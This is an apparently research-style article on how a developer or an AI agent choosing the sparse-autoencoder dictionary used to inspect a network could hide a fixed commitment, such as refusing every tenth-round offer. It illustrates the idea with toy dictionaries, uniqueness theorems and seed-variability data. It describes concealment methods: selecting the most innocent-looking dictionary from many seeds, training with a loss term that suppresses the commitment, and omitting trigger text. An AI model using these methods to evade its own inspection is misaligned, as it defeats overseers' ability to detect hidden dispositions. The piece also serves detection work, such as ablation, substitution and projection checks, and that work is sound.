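# Hiding a Commitment by Choosing the Feature Dictionary Used to Inspect a Neural Network

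## What a dictionary is, and why a commitment might be hidden from one

A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions, often many thousands, used to read the internal states of a neural network. A few entries added together approximate any given state. People label each entry, for example "French text" or "refusal of a request", and read the labels to find out what the network is computing. Feature dictionaries are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts.

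Many different dictionaries fit the same network about equally well, so someone has to choose one. Suppose the developer under inspection makes that choice, and its network's decisions depend on a fixed commitment that the developer wants to hide. The developer might be able to hide it without changing the network, by supplying a dictionary in which the commitment does not appear. An AI agent that supplied the dictionary for its own inspection would be in the same position. No published experiment seems to have tried this from start to finish, so whether it would work has to be judged from related results.

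### Activations and neurons

A language model converts text to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). This list is called an activation, written h, and has d entries. If the network is about to refuse an offer, something in its activations must cause it to refuse rather than accept.

Researchers often can't find that something by taking one entry, or neuron, at a time and noting which inputs make it respond. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the same layer can also contain neurons that respond more narrowly, and these may be dedicated to the network's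 most frequent or important concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still describes as a hypothesised cause. The idea is that the network has more concepts to store than it has neurons. It therefore stores each concept as a direction that runs across many neurons, and the directions are not at right angles to one another. Let x_i be the strength of concept i on some input and w_i its direction, with length one. If the activation is the sum of all the x_i w_i, then reading off concept i gives

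⟨w_i, h⟩ = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ x_j

The first term is the desired reading, and the rest is interference from other concepts. When only a few concepts are present at a time, most of the x_j are zero and the interference stays small. Rare concepts add little interference because they seldom appear at the same time as others, though a concept that matters a lot to the network's training objective may get a direction that overlaps less with the others even if it is rare.

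A disposition that takes effect in one unusual situation is rare in this sense, so we would expect the network to store it in a shared direction. An inspector who checks the neurons one by one would probably miss it even if nobody had hidden it.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for recovering the directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. The mathematics comes from older work on sparse coding. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first works to apply it to the activations of language models, including a small one called Pythia-70M. An SAE has two parts, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write as follows:

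z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function σ that leaves most of the results at zero. The result, z, is a list of F numbers, where F is usually much larger than d. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activation. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and z_i sets how much of direction i goes into the sum. A feature is one entry in the dictionary, made up of its direction, the inputs on which z_i is above zero, and the label that people give it. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features for one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and allowed 64 active features per token.

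Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make this quantity small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises codes with too much activity, commonly by summing the absolute values of z, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. Without a sparsity constraint, one could rotate the directions within the space they span, adjust the coefficients to match and reconstruct the activations just as well, so no single direction would have a particular meaning.

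The loss contains no term for the network's behaviour. A direction that decides between refusing and accepting affects the loss only through its contribution to the squared length of activations on the training text. If that text rarely activates the direction, the SAE can leave it out with almost no increase in loss. The omitted part remains in the difference h − ĥ. The network still runs on h, so its decisions do not change.

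The loss also does not single out one correct dictionary. The 2023 paper on Pythia-70M aimed to have a dictionary feature close to each true feature of the network, but nothing in the training guarantees this. Zhao points out that the order and scale of the features are arbitrary, which is harmless, and that reconstruction cannot reliably distinguish two concepts that always occur together, which is less harmless. Even repeating the same training with a different random seed yields a partly different set of features. Zhao advises treating an SAE as a hypothesis about the network's features that still needs testing.

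### Labels and quality scores

16,384 features are too many to label by hand, so a language model writes the labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the common procedure. The model receives examples of text on which a feature is active and drafts a label. It then predicts whether the feature is active on passages it has not seen, and the label's score is the share of correct predictions. In an older variant, described in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), a model simulates the feature's activity from the label, and the score comes from comparing the simulated activity with the real activity.

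These scores deserve less trust than they tend to get. They fail to separate trained networks from random ones, according to the title of that paper, which Gerasimov and colleagues cite for the finding that SAEs fitted to a transformer with random weights still yield plausible explanations. More importantly for hidden commitments, the scoring procedure checks a label only against the inputs that activate the feature, not against what the feature does to the output. A feature that is active in the last round of every negotiation could be labelled "last round of a negotiation" and earn a perfect score, even though it makes the network refuse.

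Dictionaries as a whole get three other scores. The first is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

EV = 1 − Σ_j Var(h_j − ĥ_j) / Σ_j Var(h_j)

where j runs over the entries of the activation. The second is the average number of active features per input, usually written L0. Fewer active features make a reconstruction easier to read and, as a rule, less exact.

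The third score, loss recovered, brings the network back in. One runs the network with ĥ in place of h and measures how well it still predicts the next token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, gives the formula

loss recovered = (H_sub − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

H_orig is the network's ordinary prediction loss, H_sub is the loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H_zero is the loss when zeros replace it. A dictionary that outputs only zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) notes. For example, if the loss is 3 normally, 8 with zeros and 3.25 with the reconstruction, the dictionary recovers 4.75 of the 5 points that zeroing adds, or 95%.

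*SAEBench* calls a good balance of sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient. All three scores are averages over a body of text, so a failure on rare behaviour barely changes them. Using the same invented numbers, suppose the situation of interest comes up at one token in 100,000, and the dictionary fails there completely, raising the loss at that token by the full 5 points. The average loss goes up by 0.00005 and loss recovered drops by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too little for anyone comparing two dictionaries to notice.

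### Commitments, and why anyone would hide one

A commitment here is a fixed disposition of the network to act in a certain way when a certain situation, its trigger, arises, whatever the other party then offers or says. Suppose a software agent sells used machinery for a company, in talks limited to ten rounds. For nine rounds it haggles as any seller would. In the tenth it refuses every offer, including offers higher than any price it asked for earlier. This refusal is a commitment because it does not depend on the bid, unlike the refusal of a firm seller who turns down only low bids.

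The economist Thomas Schelling made commitments of this kind a subject of study in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also discusses bargaining agents whose instructions are hard or impossible to change. A network with fixed weights that negotiates for a company is much like such an agent.

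A commitment helps only if the other side knows about it. Schelling calls the device "a needless surrender of flexibility unless it can be made fully evident". A machinery buyer who doesn't know about the tenth-round refusal will hold out for the tenth round, and there will be no sale. It seems, then, that a company that commits its agent should advertise the commitment.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second mover observes the first move with even slight noise. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on considering only equilibria in which nobody randomises. If players may randomise, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. In an experiment, *Perfect versus imperfect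 observability*, experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. The advantage may therefore survive noise, but a cost of observing may be a worse problem. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games a small cost of observing the leader's action leaves payoffs the same as if the action could not be observed at all. This result seems more relevant here because inspecting a neural network takes effort.

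Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract between a principal and an agent can commit the agent in dealings with outsiders who cannot see the contract at all. It cannot if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms written for other purposes can commit the agent as a side effect.

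In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) describe a game in which a proposer can keep $5 and offer a responder $1, or the reverse. If the offer is refused, both get nothing. A responder who plays for himself accepts the $1. He could instead hire a delegate who is paid only if she rejects the low offer or accepts the high one. If the proposer can read the contract, he makes the high offer. If he can see only that a delegate has been hired, there are some equilibria in which hiring her gets the responder the high offer and others in which he doesn't hire her. Koçkesen and Ok think the first kind is more reasonable, because nobody would pay a delegate to do what he would have done himself. In those equilibria, the secret contract helps the responder because the proposer guesses what is in it.

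So hiding a commitment is a poor way to deter anyone, but it still makes sense in at least three situations. The machinery seller can illustrate each.

One reason to hide a commitment is that it breaches an agreement. The company may have promised a trading platform that its agents will consider every offer on its merits. It could still tell buyers about the tenth round, so that they settle early, while hiding it from the platform.

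A side might also hide a commitment because disclosing it would reveal a bargaining limit and hurt that side. Schelling observes that when neither side knows the other's reservation price (the worst price it would accept), each tries to discover the other's and misrepresent its own. A buyer who knows that no sale can happen in the tenth round also knows that the ninth is the agent's last chance to sell. If he makes the final offer of that round, he can offer barely more than the machinery is worth to the company unsold, and a sensible agent will accept.

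The company may also hide a commitment because it plans to defect. It may never have meant to sell, and may be using nine rounds of friendly negotiation to learn the buyer's prices or to keep him from going elsewhere. If it disclosed this, the talks would end at once.

An AI agent with goals of its own could have any of the three motives, just as a company could. The chooser is the party that selects or trains the dictionary and would prefer the commitment not to be seen. The inspector is the party that has to judge from the dictionary whether the network holds such a commitment.

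### How an inspection runs

To inspect a network with a dictionary, someone first has to train the dictionary. They decide which layer to read, what text to run through the network, how many features the dictionary will have and how sparse it will be, then start training from some seed. Sometimes this work is already done. GemmaScope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* relies on, is a ready-made collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma models. A private network usually has no public collection, so the dictionary would most naturally come from the developer, who holds the weights.

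The next step, labelling, also needs text, because the labelling model drafts its descriptions from examples. If the text contains no ten-round negotiations, the SAE is unlikely to represent the refusal, and the labelling model has no examples from which to describe it. Whoever supplies the text for either step can therefore influence the result, even if someone else does the computing.

The last step is testing. Zhao separates three questions: whether the dictionary reconstructs the activations, whether its features have coherent meanings, and whether editing a feature changes behaviour in the way its label predicts. The third is the hardest to answer and the most informative. The two main tests are ablation and substitution. In ablation, the tester removes one feature's contribution from the activations and observes what changes in the output. In substitution, the tester replaces the whole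 activation with its reconstruction and checks whether the network still makes the same decision. Both tests require access to the running network, so an inspector who receives only labels and scores cannot check whether they are accurate.

A chooser can exploit this process in two ways. The first is to train several dictionaries by an ordinary recipe and hand over the one whose labels look most innocent. Each dictionary is a legitimate product of the recipe, and an inspector who repeats the run with the same seed will get the same result, so the dishonesty lies entirely in the selective reporting. The second is to train a dictionary to conceal the refusal, for instance by adding a loss term that penalizes any feature pointing in the refusal's direction. This gives the chooser far more control, but it requires knowing the direction beforehand and leaves evidence in the training code. The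 boundary between the two is not perfectly sharp, since a chooser might leave negotiations out of the training text by accident or on purpose.

Researchers have measured how much ordinary runs differ, for reasons unrelated to deception. Those measurements bear directly on picking from a batch, but they give at most a lower bound on what a chooser could achieve by training for concealment.

### Three ways to go unseen

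The network contains the commitment whichever dictionary the inspector receives. The commitment can fail to show up in the dictionary in three ways, which require different checks.

The dictionary may have no feature for the commitment, in which case the part of the activation that produces the refusal stays in the reconstruction error. Zhao warns that failing to find a clean feature does not prove that the network lacks the variable, since the layer, the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty or the text may be wrong. A substitution test should expose this case. If the reconstruction replaces the activation during the tenth round, the agent may start accepting offers. But somebody has to think of running a tenth round, because the loss is invisible on average text, as the arithmetic above shows.

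The commitment's role may instead be spread over several features. Zhao notes that a larger dictionary can reconstruct activations better while splitting one concept among several entries. The refusal might appear as the sum of four features, for deadlines, counting turns, polite declining and prices, all accurately labeled and none alarming. The substitution test does not help, because the four features together reconstruct enough for the agent to refuse as before. Ablating them one at a time may also do little if the other three are enough to produce the refusal.

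The remaining possibility is a single feature with a misleading label, as in the earlier "last round of a negotiation" example. If an agent refuses in every tenth round, its recognition of the round and its resolve to refuse always occur together, and an SAE trained on reconstruction cannot reliably separate concepts that always occur together. One feature may well carry both, and a labelling model that sees only the inputs will name it after the round. Ablating that feature in a tenth round would probably reveal the commitment, but the inspector would first have to pick it out from thousands of features with equally harmless names.

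## A small example: one network, three dictionaries

A network with three directions is enough to show how a dictionary can leave out a commitment. Let a, b and c be perpendicular unit vectors. Direction a represents talk of price, b talk of deadlines, and c the commitment to refuse. The network refuses an offer whenever the component of its activation along c exceeds 0.5.

On ordinary inputs the activation is a or b, each about half the time. One input in 1,000 comes from the final round of a negotiation, and on those inputs the activation is a + c or b + c. The component along c is 1 in final rounds and 0 otherwise, so the network refuses in every final round and only then.

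### Three ways to fit the same activations

Dictionary 1 is {a, b, c}. It rebuilds a final-round activation from two features, for instance a and c, each at strength 1.

Dictionary 2 is {a, b, (a+c)/√2, (b+c)/√2}. Dividing by √2 gives the last two entries length one. The dictionary rebuilds a + c from its third entry alone, at strength √2. A labelling model shown when the last two entries are active would call them "price talk, final round" and "deadline talk, final round", and no entry stands for the commitment.

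Dictionary 3 is {a, b}. It rebuilds a + c as a, so the component along c falls from 1 to 0 and the refusal disappears.

| | Dictionary 1 | Dictionary 2 | Dictionary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average total activity | 1.001 | 1.0004 | 1.000 |
| Squared length lost, all inputs | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Squared length lost, final rounds | 0 | 0 | 50% |
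| Decisions preserved, all inputs | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Decisions preserved, final rounds | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The 0.1% is the average squared length lost, 0.001, divided by the average total, 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 2 = 1.001. Explained variance, which is measured from the average activation instead of from zero, is 99.8% for dictionary 3.

A standard encoder can produce the codes of dictionary 2 exactly. With σ setting negative values to zero, the four strengths are

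z₁ = σ(⟨a − c, h⟩)

z₂ = σ(⟨b − c, h⟩)

z₃ = √2 σ(⟨a + c, h⟩ − 1)

z₄ = √2 σ(⟨b + c, h⟩ − 1)

If h = a, only z₁ is positive. If h = a + c, the two parts of z₁ cancel and z₃ equals √2. An ordinary sparse autoencoder could therefore learn this dictionary without tampering.

Dictionary 1 is better for the inspector because one entry accounts for the whole refusal, even if that entry has the harmless label "final round". An inspector who removes that entry in a final round will see the network stop refusing while the rest of the activation stays the same.

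### Finding the commitment in directions and errors

An inspector who knows c can check dictionary 2 without relying on labels by taking the inner product of each entry with c. The results are 0, 0, 0.71 and 0.71. At its usual strength of √2, each final-round entry adds 1 to the component along c, which is twice the threshold. The encoder also reveals the commitment, because z₁ and z₂ subtract the component along c, so even the "price talk" feature depends on the commitment being absent.

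The inspector can get c from the network's weights, because the refusal rule reads that direction. Subtracting the average activation on ordinary inputs from the average in final rounds also gives c, if the two topics are equally common in both. Either method requires access to the network and some suspicion about what to look for. Someone who has only the decoder directions has a weaker clue. Subtracting a from √2 times the third entry gives the same vector as subtracting b from √2 times the fourth, so the same unexplained direction separates each topic from its final-round version.

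Dictionary 3 captures none of c, because both of its entries are perpendicular to c. The error h − ĥ is zero on ordinary inputs and exactly c in final rounds, so an inspector in this example could find the final rounds by sorting the inputs by size of error.

Real dictionaries reconstruct nearly every activation with some error. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 features, with 40 active at a time, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The standard type of dictionary had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length one, so it lost about a sixth of their squared length. Losing another 0.1% would not be a reason to reject a dictionary.

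### Why training leans towards dictionary 2

Dictionaries 1 and 2 both reconstruct perfectly, so the usual training objective differs between them only in its penalty on total activity. In a final round, total activity is 2 with dictionary 1 and √2, or about 1.41, with dictionary 2, so the penalty favours dictionary 2.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives the general argument. When an input activates two entries, a new entry pointing in the direction of that input can reconstruct it equally well with less activity. If the dictionary can have enough entries, the best one has an entry for each ray on which the data lie. A ray is a half-line from the origin, or from the decoder's offset if it has one. The data in this example lie on four rays, through a, b, a + c and b + c, and dictionary 2 has one entry for each.

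The preference is weak here because the two dictionaries differ in total activity by only about 0.06%, averaged over all inputs. A real training run could easily stop before such a small difference had any effect. Dorrell also studies an ideal optimum with no limits on the encoder, from which we can infer the direction training pushes but not where a particular run will end.

The pressure would be clearer if final rounds occurred only in price talk. Feature c would then be active only when a was active, just as a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary cannot contain two entries nested this way unless they point in the same direction. Mutually exclusive entries, such as "price talk outside final rounds" and "price talk in final rounds", are stable. The same pressure helps explain absorption in trained dictionaries.

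Dictionary 3 is not optimal if there is room for another entry. By Dorrell's criterion, adding an entry lowers the loss whenever the largest error on any single input exceeds the weight of the sparsity penalty. The error in a final round has length at least 1, and a weight that large would switch off a and b too. So such a dictionary is more likely when the network has more concepts than the dictionary has entries, or when the training text contains no final rounds. If the text contains final rounds but the dictionary has only two entries, a least-squares fit tilts a and b slightly towards c. The rebuilt component along c is then about 0.001, still far below the threshold of 0.5.

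### When a code is unique

Researchers in signal processing studied the uniqueness of sparse codes long before anyone applied such codes to language models. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) studies the problem for general dictionaries. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the central result, which uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero.

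Suppose a code with at most m active features rebuilds an input exactly. If the spark is greater than 2m, no other code with m or fewer active features can do the same. The proof is short. Let x and y be two different codes for the same input, so that Dx = Dy and D(x − y) = 0. The nonzero entries of x − y then pick out linearly dependent columns, and there must be at least spark(D) of them. Writing ‖x‖₀ for the number of nonzero entries in x,

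‖x‖₀ + ‖y‖₀ ≥ ‖x − y‖₀ ≥ spark(D) > 2m

Since x has at most m nonzero entries, y must have more than m.

The columns of dictionary 1 are independent, so every input has only one code. The four columns of dictionary 2 are dependent, because a − b − (a+c) + (b+c) = 0, but no three of them are dependent, so the spark is 4. A spark of 4 makes codes with one active feature unique, and every input in the example has such a code. It is not enough to make codes with two active features unique.

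If the parties discuss both price and deadlines in the final round, the activation is a + b + c. Dictionary 2 can rebuild this exactly as either a + (b+c) or b + (a+c). An inspector would read the first code as "price talk" with "deadline talk, final round", and the second as "deadline talk" with "price talk, final round". The encoder given earlier instead activates both final-round entries and rebuilds the activation as a + b + 2c.

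The spark can be at most one more than the number of dimensions, and a dictionary with random Gaussian entries reaches that maximum with probability one. For the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, the maximum is 769, while codes with 40 active features need a spark of at least 81. A random dictionary would easily meet this requirement, but a trained one might not, because related concepts can have directions that nearly coincide or lie in a common plane. Computing the spark is hard because it requires searching through combinations of columns. Bruckstein and colleagues offer a simpler sufficient test based on mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. Mutual coherence is 0 for dictionary 1 and 0.71 for dictionary 2.

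### A unique code without a unique dictionary

The spark condition makes the code unique for a given dictionary, but it does not determine which dictionary to choose. Suppose again that final rounds occur only in talk of price, so that the activations are a, b and a + c. The dictionaries {a, b, c} and {a, b, (a+c)/√2} each have three linearly independent entries, and both reconstruct every activation exactly with a unique code, but only the first contains c.

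In one step of a proof in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) infer that a dictionary is unique from its large spark. They state no condition on how varied the data must be, and without one the step fails on the three activations above.

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) give conditions that make a sparse coding unique. They call a coding unique if any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with equally sparse codes differs from the original only in the order and scale of its entries. This holds if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the data contain enough samples of every combination of m entries, at varied strengths. Drawing m + 1 random samples from each combination is enough, which means nine samples for three entries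 taken two at a time.

The data in the example fail this test because a and c only occur together at equal strength, and a and b never occur together. Real data will fail it too. For 4,096 entries with 40 active, the formula gives roughly 10⁹⁸ samples, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million. That many samples are sufficient but not necessary. A dictionary may well be unique with far less data, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

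*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes the requirements. It requires fewer distinct combinations and allows noise, with an error in the recovered entries that grows in proportion to the noise. It also allows the fitted dictionary to have surplus entries, but these weaken the guarantee. If each true entry takes part in r of the combinations in the data and the fitted dictionary has s surplus entries, the theorem guarantees recovery of all but (r − 1) × s of the true entries. With three true entries and data on all three pairs, r is 2, so one surplus entry reduces the guarantee to two of the three true entries.

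Dictionary 2 shows that the third entry really can go missing. Suppose c now occurs at any strength t, so that there is plenty of variety. Then

a + tc = (1 − t)a + t(a + c)

and two entries of dictionary 2 are always enough, as they are for b + tc. The dictionary never needs an entry for c. There is one obstacle: 1 − t is negative when t exceeds 1, and most sparse autoencoders do not allow negative strengths. A commitment that sometimes registers more strongly than the topic under discussion would therefore be harder to leave out. Apart from that, a single spare entry gives a chooser room to omit the commitment with no loss of accuracy.

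Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a different argument to show that the solution is not unique. They approximate the training loss by a sum over the true concepts, each taken alone, and show that this sum is zero exactly when the autoencoder maps every concept's direction to its correct output. When the dictionary has more entries than there are concepts, many solutions meet this condition, and some contain none of the true directions, as in their example using synthetic data with four known concepts.

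Their approximation is a poor guide to rare commitments, though, because it weights each concept by how often that concept occurs alone. Concept c never occurs alone, so its weight would be zero and dictionary 3 would count as perfect.

### Different codes from the same dictionary

Fixing the dictionary does not always fix the reading. Theorem 3.2 of Nelson and colleagues concerns a dictionary with overlapping entries. In the terms of the example, the construction takes a and c and adds two blends of them:

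p = (a + κc)/√(1 + κ²)

q = (κa + c)/√(1 + κ²)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. All four entries lie in one plane, so any activation in that plane has one code in terms of a and c and another in terms of p and q. With κ = 0.5, the final-round activation a + c is either a plus c, each at strength 1, or p plus q, each at about 0.75. An encoder that uses the first code activates the commitment's own entry in every final round. An encoder that uses the second never activates it, although the reconstruction and the resulting decision are the same.

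The theorem also covers approximate reconstruction. If a continuous encoder for this dictionary activates at most m features, keeps its error below some tolerance, and produces reconstructions that use the plane in question, then another continuous encoder meets the same limits but activates different features on some inputs. A chooser might therefore reveal little even by handing over a dictionary that contains c, because an entry that is never active gets no useful label. Projection would still work, since the inner products of p and q with c are 0.45 and 0.89.

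This result concerns one constructed dictionary and does not show that every dictionary has the problem. If the spark exceeds 2m, two such codes cannot both be exact. The dictionary in the proof is also unrealistic, because all its entries lie in a space of only m dimensions, so it could not fit activations that vary in hundreds of dimensions. The second code sometimes needs negative strengths; for example, a alone is about 1.49p − 0.75q. An encoder restricted to positive strengths could still use p and q in final rounds and a elsewhere, which would be enough for a chooser.

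Nelson and colleagues describe the theorem as well known in sparse coding, and they also measured how much codes vary in practice. They trained standard sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M from different seeds and paired up the most similar entries. The paired directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only 40% of the features active in either code were active in both. Differences between the dictionaries must account for some of this mismatch, so the 40% figure does not isolate the effect in the theorem. Still, it suggests that comparing lists of directions overstates how similar two codes for the same input are.

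### Assumptions that real networks may violate

The same authors also prove a positive result. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if their errors are small enough and four further conditions hold. First, the entries active across any two inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another. Second, each entry must sometimes be the only active entry that two inputs share. Third, any two entries must sometimes be active in separate inputs that share no active entry. Fourth, the strengths of entries that are active together must vary independently enough to fill some region, rather than keep a fixed ratio.

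The last condition replaced a weaker one. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues began checking their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and found that the weaker condition did not support the theorem. They regard violations of the new condition as pathological for ordinary activations. That may be right for most concepts, but a commitment can violate the condition. If the trigger always registers at the same strength, and the commitment always takes effect at full strength when the trigger appears, the two keep a fixed ratio. This happens in the final rounds of the example, which is why a single entry can stand for both a topic and a refusal.

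The uniqueness theorems also assume that the encoder finds the best available code. Nelson and colleagues tested this on synthetic data made from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions, using a variant that allows negative strengths. The active features overlapped by 91% between runs when a separate sparse-coding algorithm computed the codes, but by only 49% when the autoencoders' own encoders did. On Pythia-160M the separate algorithm did worse than the encoders, so an inspector could not rely on recomputing the codes to fix the problem.

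A more basic assumption is that the network stores its concepts as directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies this for networks trained to classify inputs whose labels depend on hidden variables. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels require, the part of its best representation that affects the output is linear in those variables. If the variables are also sparse and a spark condition holds, dictionary learning can in principle recover each variable. With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In simulations where the labels required eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders had lower error than linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, and both had almost zero error at eight or more.

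Language models are not classifiers of this simple kind, so it is unclear whether they would encode a commitment along a single direction or a curve. If a network encoded its commitment along a curve, the direction would change with the topic or the size of the offer. A dictionary could not then list a single c, and projecting its entries onto one direction could miss part of the refusal.

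## The same dictionary trained again with different random seeds

The uniqueness theorems don't establish how far two ordinary training runs diverge. To measure this, researchers retrain the dictionary on the same network and text, changing only the seed, which sets the dictionary's random starting values. The training loss has many local minima, so a different start can lead to a different dictionary. The seed is probably the least suspicious setting for a chooser to vary.

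### Pairing the features of two runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they matched the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in the first dictionary with exactly one in the second so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. A feature with no real counterpart is still paired, but with a dissimilar feature.

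They ran the pairing once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when each feature is active. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and the cosine is at least 0.7 in both. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so they are unlikely to reach a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, by chance. The similarities also fell into two groups, one high and one low, so the threshold mostly separates features that have a counterpart from features that don't.

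By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger language model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features per token, and higher after longer training.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that goes to zero. Nine runs are not many to extrapolate from, but nothing in these results suggests that a modest number of dictionaries would include every feature this recipe can produce.

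Unshared features had less accurate labels on average, but many had good ones. One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to illustrate the point, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a specific and accurate label can disappear from a dictionary when only the seed changes. Someone choosing a dictionary to hide a commitment would want the label "refuses every offer in the tenth round" to disappear in the same way.

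### Reappearance across 96 runs

With only two runs, one can't tell a feature that appears half the time from one that almost never appears. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 to estimate a rate for each feature. They took one dictionary as the reference and searched the other 95 for a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The reappearance rate of feature i is then

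p_i = (number of other runs with a match for feature i) / 95

The mean rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% fell in between.

The mean rate is the share of features that another run reproduces on average, so we can compare it with the 42% on Pythia-160M. Part of the gap is probably because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter definition, which requires the encoder directions to match too. They also used a different model and a dictionary twice as large. The pairing method seems to matter little, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches with the Hungarian algorithm.

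The type of dictionary matters more. TopK dictionaries keep only the k largest feature strengths, while ReLU dictionaries, the older type, use a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU dictionaries, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. With just over 60 active features per token, 81% of ReLU features were stable and 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. But the ReLU dictionary explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. A chooser who wants results to vary between seeds can therefore justify using TopK on the grounds that it explains more variance.

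In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M, where TopK dictionaries were among the most consistent types, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between paired features. They tuned each type for consistency and averaged over all features, including the many rarely active ones in their ReLU dictionaries. Those choices may explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have settled it.

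The rates also depend on other ordinary settings, such as the layer, the number of features active per token and the length of training. In GPT-2, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4 and only 3% at layer 10. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M from three seeds and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features were stable. With 256, only 3% were, partly because most of the dictionary never became active, but even among the active features only about 16% were stable. Longer training reduces instability up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to ten billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

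### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues also asked whether the features that appear with some seeds but not others do anything important. They set selected features to zero, rebuilt the activations from what remained, and measured the explained variance. They then put these reconstructions into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token.

To make the comparison fair, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. They drew the features at random and repeated each draw ten times. Four average unstable features are active on 0.72% of tokens between them, so this comparison if anything favours the unstable group. Removing unstable features still barely changed the explained variance and made prediction only slightly worse,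 while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage to both.

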